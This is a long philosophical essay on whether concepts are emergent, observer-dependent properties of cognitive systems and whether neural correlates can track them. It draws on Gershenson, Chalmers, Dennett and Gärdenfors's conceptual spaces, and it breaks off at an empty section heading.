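# Are concepts emergent properties of cognitive systems, and can neural correlates track them?

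## What are concepts, and what would count as finding one in the brain?

A concept is whatever lets a thinker sort things into kinds and reason about them. Someone with the concept of an apple can pick the apples out of a mixed bowl of fruit, whether they are red or green. She can guess that an apple she has never cut open has pips in it, and she can plan a pie when there is no apple in the house. If she learns that apples float, she can apply this to other apples. Few of the psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists who study concepts doubt that categorising, inferring and remembering depend on them. But they disagree about what sort of thing a concept is and whether one could be found in a brain.

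In *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats* (2002), a paper on simulated animals called animats, Carlos Gershenson proposed that concepts are properties of a whole cognitive system acting in its environment, not objects stored inside it. He also wrote that nobody should expect a straightforward match between concepts and the activity of neurons. (He used the spelling "koncept" to distinguish his notion from the word's many other uses.) Judging these claims requires some idea of what else concepts might be, and of what it would take for brain activity to match one.

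### Representations, abilities or abstract objects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main philosophical views of what concepts are. The default view in cognitive science is that they are mental representations, meaning items in the mind that stand for things in the world and are presumably realised somehow in the brain. The concept of an apple is then part of both the thought that apples are sweet and the thought that apples are cheap this week, much as one word appears in many sentences. Defenders argue that this explains how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts, and how a train of thought can be both reasonable and a physical process.

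The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people believe many things they have never represented to themselves. Most people believe that wild zebras do not wear overcoats, though few have ever considered the matter. He also described a chess computer that an onlooker may fairly say thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program has that content. Gershenson needs cases like this, in which a description fits the behaviour of the whole system but no inner item corresponds to it. But the chess example is less convincing for concepts, because it concerns a policy, and a chess program does normally contain something that stands for the queen.

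Other philosophers, many of them influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, hold that a concept is an ability. On this view, having the concept of an apple means being able to tell apples from other things and draw suitable inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that an inner item, such as a mental image, would add nothing to this. Even if an image comes to mind whenever a person thinks of apples, something must still explain what makes it stand for apples, and a second inner item would need the same explanation. Critics reply that abilities need explaining too. Saying that someone can tell apples from pears doesn't explain how she does it, and the best explanation may well involve representations.

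The remaining view is that concepts are meanings, which are abstract objects. Its usual form identifies concepts with what the logician Gottlob Frege called senses, the ways in which expressions present things. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man, but someone who knows both names can still learn that Orwell is Blair, so the names must differ in something besides the man they name. Christopher Peacocke adds that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, and a concept that nobody has cannot be a representation in somebody's mind. Those who think concepts are mental representations reply that a type of representation can exist before anyone has an instance of it. The standing difficulty for the abstract-object view is to explain how thinkers have access to objects that have no causes or effects. Saying that thinkers "grasp" them is a metaphor that still needs an explanation.

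What a neuroscientist could hope to find depends on which view is right. If concepts are representations, a neuroscientist can look for them in the head, though a single recording captures only one instance of a concept. If they are abilities, a search could find the machinery that gives a person the ability, as it might for riding a bicycle, but not the ability itself. If they are abstract objects, the brain contains at most whatever lets a thinker grasp them. Gershenson's position is closest to the abilities view, since he held that a system exhibits knowledge more than it possesses it. All three views allow for some neural correlate.

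### Five questions that research mixes up

The philosopher Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, argues that researchers on concepts are often at cross purposes because they are answering different questions. He separates five:

- What type of entity is a concept?
- What individuates it, so that it is the concept of an apple and not of an orange?
- How do thinkers acquire it, if they are not born with it?
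- What is it to possess it?
- What is it to activate it, that is, what goes on in the mind or brain when someone uses it on a particular occasion?

The most important distinction for brain research is between possessing a concept and activating it. A person in dreamless sleep still possesses the concept of an apple but is presumably not activating it. A brain state that comes and goes with thoughts of apples can therefore only be a correlate of activation. A correlate of possession would have to persist between those thoughts, as a pattern of connections between neurons can.

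Psychologists' methods divide along the same line. Eleanor Rosch measured how quickly people judged statements such as "an apple is a fruit" and "a coconut is a fruit", and found that they were faster with more typical fruits. This speed is evidence about activation. Frank Keil told children a story in which someone shaves part of a raccoon, dyes it to look like a skunk and puts a sac of smelly stuff inside it. Most of the younger children said that the animal was now a skunk, while most of the older ones said it was still a raccoon. The children could take their time and give reasons, so their answers are evidence about which concepts they possessed. Khalidi concludes that theories based on these two kinds of experiment explain different things and so are not rivals. For a similar reason, he doubts that much of the brain imaging done so far could reveal the correlates of concepts proper.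 That may be too strong, since a person presumably possesses any concept she activates. But researchers do have to decide whether an imaging study is testing possession or activation before its results can count for or against Gershenson.

A concept is also easily confused with a "conception", the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's term for the information a person has stored about a thing. A cider maker and a four-year-old may share the concept of an apple but have very different conceptions of it. If their brains respond differently to the word "apple", the difference may only reflect how much more the cider maker knows.

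### What a neural correlate is

The usual definition of a neural correlate comes from the study of consciousness. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2000) defined it as a minimal system whose states are sufficient for the corresponding mental states, such as pain or seeing a horizontal line. Minimal means that no smaller part of the system would be sufficient by itself. Without this condition, the whole brain would count as a correlate of every conscious state. Chalmers did not require the correlate to be necessary as well, because two different systems might each be enough to produce the same mental state.

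Chalmers requires a neural correlate to be sufficient for an experience only in a normally working brain, since hardly anyone thinks that a piece of visual cortex kept active in a jar would see anything. Within a working brain, though, the match must hold for unusual inputs and limited electrical stimulation as well as for everyday situations. Unusual inputs help distinguish the candidates because in everyday vision the retina and the early and late visual areas all change together with what a person sees. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues separated them by showing monkeys a different image in each eye, which in humans makes perception alternate between the two. When a monkey signalled that it saw horizontal stripes, many neurons tuned to vertical stripes kept firing in the primary visual cortex, an early stage, but almost none did in the inferior temporal cortex, a much later one. The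 later area is thus the better candidate for a correlate of what the monkey sees.

Chalmers's definition also works for concepts, though he was not writing about them. A neural correlate of using the concept of an apple would be a minimal neural system in which a certain state is enough, in a normal brain, for the person to be using that concept. The definition allows one mental state to have several correlates, so thoughts of apples could have correlates even if two people used different circuits for them.

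Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, thinks minimal sufficiency is the wrong standard. Sufficiency is much stronger than correlation. His watch may read five whenever the pub opens, but he cannot open the pub early by turning the watch forward. His main complaint is that the best-known findings do not meet the standard. For example, the fusiform face area is a patch of cortex whose activity correlates with seeing faces. Damage there can impair the experience of faces, and stimulation can alter it. But the brain can also represent things unconsciously, so activity in this patch is not enough for a conscious experience. Mckilliam proposes that researchers instead look for difference-makers, parts of the brain through which one can change the mental state in specific and systematic ways. Despite such criticism, minimal sufficiency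 is still used in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings made inside the human skull.

### Accompanying, tracking and being identical

The claim that a concept has a neural correlate can be weak or very strong. The weakest version is that some neural state accompanies the concept. For example, when a particular person thinks of apples in a particular task, her brain does something that it does not do when she thinks of pears. A stronger version is that a neural measure tracks the concept across situations, and perhaps across people, so that the measure is the same when the concept is the same and different when the concept differs. The strongest version is identity, meaning that the neural state is the concept.

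Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer measures that make tracking precise. Their own example is a search for a neural response to the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one green, a response to colour will pass for a response to ripeness. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a variety that can be green when ripe. Pohl and colleagues write *s* for the feature of interest, *r* for the neural response and *n* for other features that might vary. Entropy, *H*, is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. Mutual information, *I*, is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows another variable. A vertical bar means "given". Three measures follow, each running from 0 to 1:

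- Sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*). It is 1 when one can read the feature off the response without error.
- Specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*). It is 1 when the feature alone fixes the response.
- Invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*). It is 1 when, for a given value of the feature, nothing else under study makes a difference to the response.

The same measures can be applied to concepts instead of ripeness. Suppose a volunteer is prompted to think of an apple or a pear by either a picture or a word, with all four combinations equally frequent, and her brain produces a different pattern for each. There is one bit of uncertainty about the fruit, and the pattern removes all of it, so sensitivity is 1. There are two bits of uncertainty about the pattern, and the fruit accounts for only one of them, so specificity is 0.5. For a given fruit, whether the prompt was a picture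 or a word determines all the remaining variation in the pattern, so invariance is 0. A computer program trained to guess the fruit from the pattern could be right every time, but the pattern would still not track the concept, because it changes with the type of prompt even when the concept stays the same.

Real brains will not reach a specificity of 1, because noise, arousal and wandering attention all affect neurons. A fair test of tracking should therefore require high sensitivity and high invariance to changes that leave the concept the same. Tracking is harder to test for concepts than for ripeness, because an experimenter can check whether an apple is ripe but has to infer which concept a volunteer is using from what the volunteer says and does.

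Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the rest of the brain uses the information in a neural response, a property they call functionality. The best evidence for this comes from intervention, because statistics alone cannot establish it. For instance, stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion biased reports of the motion towards that direction.

A response could pass all these tests without being identical with the concept. As Mckilliam notes, someone who thinks that mental states are brain states and someone who thinks that mind and brain are separate can accept the same correlates. Khalidi raises a more practical problem with an experiment in which people in a scanner read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words raised activity in or beside the areas that move the matching parts of the body. This motor activity may be part of the concept of kicking, or the concept may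 lie elsewhere and activity may spread from it to the motor areas. The experiment used functional MRI, which can't easily distinguish these possibilities because it resolves events about a second apart, while people can process a concept in a few hundred milliseconds.

Gershenson's denial matters most if it concerns tracking. Hardly anyone disputes that something happens in the brain when people think of apples, and if concepts are not inside the system at all, they cannot be identical to anything in the brain.

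### Levels, and the gap between the two claims

Gershenson also held that concepts belong to a different level of study from chemistry and neurons. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr published what is now the best-known scheme of levels in cognitive science. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates it with a cash register. The computational level explains what the machine works out and why. It adds, and addition suits shopping because, among other things, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill. The algorithmic level explains how the machine adds, which is by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The implementational level covers the wires and transistors. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation in which wholes stand above their parts. Placing concepts at Marr's computational level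 therefore does not make them emergent.

A property of a whole system can still have a correlate in one of its parts. Adding up a bill is something the whole cash register does, but an engineer can find the circuit whose state tracks the running total. Similarly, being conscious is a property of a whole creature, but Chalmers lists several proposals for its neural correlate, most of which involve the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Those proposals may be wrong, but it makes sense to look for a correlate. So even if concepts are properties of whole systems, neural measures may still be able to track them. Conversely, a concept could be an object in the head and have no constant neural signature, because each brain might store it in its own way.

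Gershenson needs a further premise to get from the claim about properties to the claim about correlates. One candidate is that very different neural states can produce the same concept while sharing nothing a neuroscientist could measure. Another is externalism, the view that what a concept is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history, so that two brains in the same state might have different concepts. Gershenson himself relied on a third, that an observer's judgement decides whether a system has a concept at all. Brain recordings can test the first premise directly, but they are much less useful for testing the other two, because a thinker's history and an observer's judgement are not in the brain under study.

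## What is the argument that concepts are properties and not objects?

In his 2002 paper, Gershenson defined a koncept as an abstraction from perceptions or from other koncepts. By his definition, a system has a koncept of an object if it can detect different instances of that object. He meant this to cover animals and machines as well as people, so he needed a test that works without conversation. In a footnote, he asked readers to imagine being Martians newly arrived on Earth and to consider how they would judge whether humans have koncepts without using language.

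### The argument step by step

He did not number his premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An observer can tell whether a system has a koncept only from what it says, or from what it does when the observer believes it is using the koncept.
2. Koncepts arise from the interactions of the system's components with one another and of the system with its environment.
3. Anyone who opens the system to look for koncepts will therefore find nothing. The system has them as properties and not as objects.
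4. Koncepts are "in the observer, not in the system", unless the system is observing itself.
5. So nobody should expect a straight correlation between koncepts and what happens at the chemical or neuronal level.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about the observer. Directly after making it, Gershenson wrote that "because of this" he expected no correlation with neurophysiology. He then restated the point, "in other words," as the claim that natural systems have koncepts as properties. He seems to have thought of the two claims as one idea, but they are different. A stone's mass is a property that nobody will find as a separate item by splitting the stone open, yet the stone has the same mass whether or not anyone weighs it.

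### The frog that has no concept of a fly

Gershenson gives the example of a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, fast-moving objects and ignores other things. An observer may therefore say that the frog has a koncept of such objects. Flies are the only such objects where the frog lives, so it gets fed. But Gershenson says that it does not have the koncept of a fly, for two reasons. One, presumably meant partly as a joke, is that frogs do not speak English. The other is that the frog also snaps at things other than flies. If it snaps at a pellet on a thread as readily as at a fly, its behaviour gives no grounds for saying that it distinguishes flies from everything else.

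He concluded from this that any system must show regularities in perception that lead to regularities in action before it can have a koncept. Whether such regularities are enough is "subjective", and the observer has to judge. So even on his account, whether an animal has a koncept depends partly on facts about the animal. A frog that snapped at random would not have one, whatever the observer thought.

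In the companion essay *Contextuality*, Gershenson argues that a frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, because it has no concept of a fly to misapply. In his view, only an outsider who has that concept, such as a philosopher, can say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. He is right that the frog does not misclassify the pellet by its own standard. But a frog that caught only pellets would starve, and that would be a failure for the frog even if nobody was watching.

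He took the example from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which is mostly about nerve fibres, not behaviour. The experimenters laid each frog under a moist cloth, where it kept still, and placed a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. They used magnets to move small objects around the inside of the hemisphere while they recorded from single fibres running from the eye to the brain. They found four main groups of fibres. Fibres in one group responded when a small dark object with a curved edge entered a particular patch of the visual field, and responded more if the object moved in jerks. They did not respond to the long straight edge of a larger object.

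In one test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. A fibre of this group did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Changing the light level made little difference. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

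Gershenson's example therefore has a candidate neural correlate. The fibres respond to roughly the things that make a frog snap, and lighting and background have little effect on their response. He cited the paper but did not discuss the fibres.

The match is imperfect. Each fibre covers only a small patch of the visual field, so a correlate of the frog's koncept would have to include many of them. A fibre may also keep firing after an object has entered its patch and stopped, whereas a frog will starve among food that does not move. Because the frogs could not hunt during the recordings, the experiment does not show that these fibres trigger the snap. A defender of Gershenson could say that the fibres detect a stimulus, and that having a koncept also requires the link from stimulus to action. Even then, researchers could look for the correlate further along the path from the eye to the tongue.

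### No car contains a traffic jam

If observers could ascribe koncepts only on the basis of behaviour, this would limit their evidence but would not show where koncepts are. Before X-rays, a doctor had to use the pain, the swelling and the angle of the limb to judge that a leg was broken, but the fracture was still in the patient. Gershenson gave a further reason for relying on behaviour, which also concerns evidence. People feel that they possess knowledge because they can tell one another about the feeling, but other systems may have the same feeling without anyone being able to know it.

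His behavioural test is also hard to apply to people who are doing nothing. A woman lying still in a scanner and thinking about apples does nothing that would show an observer she has the concept. To say that she has it, one has to appeal to what she would say or do if asked. Something about her must make it true that she would respond that way, and her brain is the obvious place to start looking.

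The step from interactions to the absence of correlates is no safer. Like the running total in a cash register, a property of the whole system may still have a correlate, and the correlate need not be in any one part. A traffic jam, for example, forms as each driver brakes for the car in front, and it can drift backwards while every car in it moves forwards. No single car contains the jam, but the positions of the cars track it. An aerial photograph shows where the jam is, because there are more cars per hundred metres there, whatever their make or colour, and another photograph a minute later shows which way the jam is moving.

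Finding a correlate of this kind depends on measuring the right feature of the system. Studying one car, or the colours of all the cars, would not help, because what matters is the spacing between them. Similarly, a neuroscientist might find nothing in any one neuron and still find a pattern across thousands that correlates with a concept. Failing to find concepts as objects inside the system is therefore a poor test of whether such a pattern exists.

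Almost twenty years later, the same gap appeared in a different form in *Intelligence as information processing* (Gershenson, 2021). The paper contrasts electronic computers, in which each piece of information has a precise physical location, with people, whose memories "are not physically at a specific location". If memories are spread over many connections between neurons, their correlates will be spread out too. That makes them harder to find, but a traffic jam is also spread out, and it can still be located.

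He also claimed that even a simulation of every neuron, molecule or particle in a brain would not produce anything like a mind. One of his reasons was that interactions generate new information at several scales. But a simulation of every particle would have to include their interactions. A sufficiently good simulation of every car and driver on a motorway would have traffic jams, even though its programmer had not explicitly coded them.

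The traffic jam comparison is less convincing in one respect, because an aerial photograph shows the whole jam, while a brain recording leaves out the environment, which Gershenson counted among the sources of koncepts. If externalists are right, that omission could matter, but the problem would not depend on who was observing the system.

### Would dependence on an observer rule out a correlate?

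Khalidi calls a view of concepts "ascriptive" if it makes their identity depend on the judgement of observers or interpreters. Gershenson went further and placed koncepts in the observer. Even if he was right, it would not follow that koncepts have no neural correlates.

A property can depend entirely on observers and still correlate very well with something physical. For example, a banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it as worth ten pounds. A chemist could not find that value by analysing the note, and the note may become worthless when the bank withdraws it. But a ticket machine can tell tens from twenties by their size and ink, because people judge a note's value by those features.

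Observers judge a frog by its behaviour, which its nervous system largely produces. Suppose one biologist applies the same standard to many frogs in the same surroundings. If some pass and others fail, their brains or bodies must differ somewhere, and a neuroscientist can look for the difference. The frogs that pass might not all share the same feature, but finding out requires studying the frogs, because the answer can't be inferred from observer-dependence.

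Observer-dependence does threaten the idea of a single correct list of koncepts to look for. One biologist may credit the frog with a koncept of food and another with a koncept of small, dark, moving things. Both rely on the same snap of the tongue, and the same brain state accompanies both koncepts. If only the observer's judgement decides between them, no recording can show that either biologist is wrong. Gershenson made a similar point in 2021, when he wrote that one brain state could refer to different mental states for different people. Experiments may not remove the disagreement altogether, but they can narrow it, for instance by offering the frog dead flies, which are food but do not move.

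In *On the Notion of Cognition*, Gershenson again described cognition as "rather observed than possessed", and held that it does not depend on how a system works inside. A bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not in the context of chess, and in a suitable context one may even say that a rock knows how to fall. He denied that this led to "radical relativism" or let observers say whatever they liked, because people share a world and test their descriptions of it against experience. But if experience of a frog can show that some descriptions of it are better than others, then the frog must have features that make them better, so its koncepts are not wholly in the observer.

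### Dennett's better version

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) probably gives the best defence of the idea that mental states depend on interpretation. Its topic is belief, but the account applies to concepts with little change. Dennett described a strategy called the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. He held that a system has beliefs just when this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that having beliefs involves nothing more.

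Dennett excluded objects such as lecterns from this strategy because attributing beliefs and desires to them gives no new predictions. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but anyone could already predict that it would stay there. With people and animals, the strategy gives many new predictions, and often no other method is practical. An observer who credits a frog with a koncept of small, dark, moving things can predict that it will snap at a dangled scrap of meat, without knowing anything about its nerves.

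Dennett's early statements were closer to Gershenson's. Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett based the decision to treat a computer as having beliefs on whether doing so was useful, and set aside whether it "really" has any. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage the view that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

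He used an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick to show what an observer without the stance would miss. In it, Martians know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers and voice, with the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real regularity.

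Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of a real regularity more exact. He considered a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. If the dots are random, no shorter message will do. He proposed that a pattern is real if a description shorter than the full list of dots exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern can therefore exist without an observer.

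His other example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. Under this rule, a shape of five cells called a glider reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. The glider moves across a grid of fixed cells. Like a traffic jam, it is not a component of anything. Anyone with a list of the cells that are on can work out exactly where each glider is.

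A much larger configuration, of perhaps ten trillion cells, could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knew how to read it could predict its next move far more easily than by applying the rule to every cell, while anyone else would see only dots. The cells would completely determine the state of the game, but nobody could find the correspondence without already having some idea of chess. This is a more promising model for Gershenson than the frog because it shows how a correlate could exist and still be far from obvious at the lower level.

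Dennett did leave observers a choice between equally real patterns. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella in slightly different ways. Both predict her behaviour well, and both attribute their failures to noise. They may even disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself, and one of them will be wrong about that, but the other may do worse on other occasions, so that neither comes out ahead over the years. In that case, Dennett thought, there is no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. But he did not think the patterns are in the observers. He attributed a view like that to the philosopher Richard Rorty, and objected that it could not explain why interpreting people as having beliefs predicts what they do while astrology does not.

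Dennett's account, the best defence of observer-dependence, also gives a reason to expect that neuroscientists will find something inside the head. A simple thermostat may have a state that one could call a belief that the room is too cold, but if the same device is connected to a water tank, that state will be about the water level. Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat eyes, ears, some facts about geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being rebuilt. He concluded that if the behaviour of a creature as versatile as a human being is to be predictable, there are severe limits on how the creature can be built inside. However, he thought it rash to assume that each belief has its own place in the brain.

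### Who observes the observer?

To say that a frog has a koncept of small, dark, moving things, a biologist needs concepts of her own, such as darkness and motion. If a system's concepts are always in whoever observes it, then hers must be in somebody who observes her, and that person needs concepts too, and so on without end. If the biologist has her concepts whether or not anyone observes her, then at least one system has concepts in its own right. It would then be odd to deny them to other systems merely because somebody observes them.

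Dennett faced this problem in a thought experiment in which a Martian and a human bet on what will happen after a telephone call. In the call, Mrs Gardner learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner. The Martian calculates the path of every particle, while the human just expects a car to arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. But a Martian who makes a bet already treats its opponent as having beliefs, and must think of itself in the same way. Dennett accepted that such Martians might not see humans as believers, but he denied that they could lack the concept of a believer.

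One way to stop the regress is to require less of the observer. *Detection and emergence* (2011) makes levels of organisation depend on an observer's detectors, and allows the observer to be a computing device or a scientific model. The observer then doesn't need concepts, since a detector can respond to something without having a concept of it. But a frog also has detectors. If a set of detectors is enough to make an observer, the frog can be the observer of its own flies, and its koncepts are again inside the frog. Gershenson himself counted animals and other systems among the observers who give things meaning.

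Another way to end the regress is to put something inside the observer. *Physics and Logical Openness in Cognitive Models* calls the observer an "emergence detector" and describes an intelligent observer as one that builds representations of the world by processes associated with "inner codes". But this requires the kind of inner item that Gershenson said nobody would find.

Gershenson wrote that koncepts are not in the system, but he added an exception in parentheses for cases where the system is the observer, which he called "self-contemplation". He did not develop the idea. The exception stops the regress, because a biologist who reflects on her own koncepts can have them without another observer. But it also excludes most of the human evidence from his argument. Volunteers in brain experiments on concepts can usually say what they are thinking about, so they are observing themselves,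 and his reason for expecting no neural correlate does not apply to them. He could restrict the exception to moments of actual reflection, but then the concept of an apple would be in a cook's head only while she noticed that she was thinking about apples, and not while she was simply peeling them.

Putting koncepts in the observer raises a further problem because observers have brains. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of attempts to measure emergence, argues that whatever a particular human brain has worked out must show up in the structure of its neural network, whether or not it is true of the outside world. If so, Gershenson's premise would move the neural correlate to the observer's brain rather than eliminate it, and a neuroscientist looking for the correlate of the frog's koncept would need to record from the biologist.

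Creatures that nobody observes are also a problem for Gershenson's view. Frogs were catching insects for many millions of years before there were any biologists, and it is hard to believe that they acquired koncepts when someone first noticed them. Gershenson could reasonably answer that an ancient frog had a koncept if an observer would have ascribed one to it. But this observer is imaginary, and the truth of the answer depends only on facts about the frog and its pond. The answer brings him close to Dennett's view that where there are intelligent beings, "the patterns must be there to be described".

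### A strong and a weak conclusion

Gershenson concluded that he did not expect "any neurophysiological correlation with any konceptual model", then wrote a couple of sentences later that he did not expect "any straight correlation" at the chemical or neuronal level. His conclusion can be read as saying that nothing in the brain correlates reliably with a koncept, or, more weakly, that there is no simple match, such as one neuron or one fixed circuit for each koncept.

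The strong reading conflicts with other parts of the same paper. In the introduction, Gershenson quoted the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who wrote that knowledge about categories is grounded in the sensorimotor regions of the brain. Gärdenfors's reason was that damage to one of these regions destroys the processing of the categories that use it. Gershenson presented his own models as agreeing with this. Such damage shows only that a category depends on the region, not that the region's activity tracks the category. Similarly, a cinema needs electricity to show any film, but you can't tell which film is on from the state of the power supply. Still, if damage to different regions destroys different categories, at least some facts about neurons correlate with what a person knows.

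In a similar passage in his conclusions, he wrote that light from a cup activates receptors in the eye, and that this activates a circuit that people relate to the word "cup". He inferred that koncepts depend on their user. But the user is whoever has the circuit, and the observer can be someone else. The circuit he describes is already something like a neural correlate. His simulated animals raise the same difficulty, since their program stores each koncept as a data structure that anyone can inspect. He called these structures metaphors for the koncepts of natural systems.

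The weak reading fits all of this. Gershenson could accept that brain damage destroys knowledge of categories and that seeing a cup activates a circuit, and still deny that the same circuit serves the same koncept in every person or on every occasion. But he would then need evidence about brains, which neither his remarks about observers nor the mathematical comparison in his conclusions provides. The comparison is that infinitely many planes pass through any straight line, just as infinitely many more complicated functions reproduce a given function exactly. So a model that behaves like an animal may still work quite differently from the animal's brain. This is a good reason to examine the brain directly rather than infer the mechanism from behaviour alone.

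The weak reading would be hard to defend if the same neurons responded for years to photographs of apples, drawings of apples and the written word. It would gain support if the neural activity that accompanies thinking of apples changed from week to week while the person's concept of an apple stayed the same.

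## How do conceptual spaces describe concepts above the level of neurons?

To say that a person's concept of an apple stayed the same while her neural activity changed, we need a way to describe the concept without mentioning neurons. Peter Gärdenfors, whom Gershenson quoted on the sensorimotor regions, has worked on such a description since about 1990. He treats concepts as regions of a conceptual space, a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or sweetness. Similar things are close together in this space.

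### Symbols, spaces and networks

In an early paper, *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors described cognition at three levels. At the symbolic level, thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, as in logic or a conventional computer program. At the subconceptual level, it is activity spreading through a network of simple connected units, such as neurons. He put the conceptual level, which uses geometric representations, between these two.

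Gärdenfors thought each of the other levels leaves something out. A program can contain the symbol "apple" and a rule that apples are fruit, but its programmer has to supply the symbols, and nothing in the rules explains how a system could acquire a new one. Logic also has no natural way to represent similarity, such as orange being closer to yellow than to blue. A neural network can learn to sort apples from pears, but the engineers who trained it may be unable to say what it represents. At the conceptual level, an apple has a position among other fruits, and the word "apple" gets its meaning from its link to a region around that position.

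Gärdenfors also called the levels perspectives. They are different ways of viewing a single system, not parts of the brain. One can view the system as a network whose activity changes quickly, or as a space whose structure changes slowly as the network learns.

### Dimensions, regions and prototypes

Each quality dimension has a shape. Weight is a line that starts at zero, while hue is a circle, because purple is next to red. Some dimensions can't be perceived separately. Nobody can see the hue of a plum without also seeing how bright it is, so hue, brightness and saturation together make up one domain, colour, while size belongs to another. Psychologists often find the dimensions by asking people how similar things are, then looking for a space with few dimensions in which the distances match the answers.

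Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018) set out the usual mathematics in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*. Within a domain, distance is Euclidean, or straight-line. Across domains, it is the sum of the distances within each domain. Similarity is *e*^(−*cd*), where *d* is the distance and *c* is a constant that sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. It is 1 for identical things and approaches 0 for very different ones.

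*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) defines a property, such as red, as a region of a single domain, and a concept as a set of regions in several domains. The concept of a dog covers regions for shape, size, sound, smell and more. Each domain is weighted by how much it matters to the concept, and a dog's shape usually matters more than its smell.

Gärdenfors's best-known claim is that the regions for natural properties and concepts are convex, meaning that any point between two points in a region is also in that region. If two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. If the claim is right, no language has a single word for "green or orange", because the two colours occupy separate patches of the space. Studies of colour words in many languages have supported this well. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) also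 cites an experiment on American vowels. When the experimenters plotted each sound by two of its characteristic frequencies, the examples that listeners recognised as one vowel filled a convex region. Object categories provide some evidence too. When Igor Douven asked volunteers to classify drawings of vessels as vases or bowls, their answers fitted convex regions with few exceptions.

A convex region has a centre, which gives a simple explanation of why some members of a category seem more typical than others. A robin is near the centre of the region for birds, and a penguin is near the edge. Conversely, if a person starts with one prototype for each category and puts every new thing in the category with the nearest prototype, each border runs halfway between two prototypes. The result is called a Voronoi partition, and with Euclidean distance its regions are always convex.

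A learner can take the average of a few examples as the prototype, then use the partition to classify things she has never met. Gärdenfors uses this to partly explain how children learn nine or ten words a day, often from a single example each. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) points out that the same kind of space can hold remembered examples instead of an average.

### An item between an apple and a melon

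Suppose a cook sorts fruit by sweetness and size, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Her prototype apple is at (0.6, 0.5) and her prototype melon is at (0.7, 0.9). Someone hands her a fruit at (0.62, 0.72), slightly sweeter than the prototype apple but much bigger. She classifies it by comparing its distances from the two prototypes. She can compare the squared distances instead, since the smaller distance also has the smaller square.

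| Weighting | Squared distance from apple | Squared distance from melon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.02² + 0.22² = 0.0488 | 0.08² + 0.18² = 0.0388 | Melon |
| Sweetness weighted 4 | 4 × 0.02² + 0.22² = 0.0500 | 4 × 0.08² + 0.18² = 0.0580 | Apple |

The equal weights might suit a cook packing a crate, and the heavier weight on sweetness might suit one making a dessert. The fruit is classified as an apple at any sweetness weight above about 2.7. The heavier weight tilts the border between the regions, so the fruit is now on the other side of it, although neither the fruit nor the prototypes have moved.

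Context has similar effects on ordinary words. "Roe" and "caviar" both mean fish eggs, but Gärdenfors observes that "roe" emphasizes their biology and "caviar" their use as food. In "two cups of apple", the material matters, not the shape.

The example partly supports Gershenson. A neuroscientist who found both prototypes in the cook's brain could not tell from them alone what the cook would call the fruit. But the weights presumably depend on what the cook is attending to, and that is also a fact about her brain. A neuroscientist who recorded the weights as well as the prototypes could predict the cook's answer.

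It also raises a problem for any test of tracking. A neural measure should stay the same while the concept does, but the cook's concept of an apple changed only if the concept is the region rather than the prototype. In that case, a neural pattern that stayed the same would have failed to track it. An experimenter has to choose between these two definitions before looking at the recordings.

### How a network could produce regions

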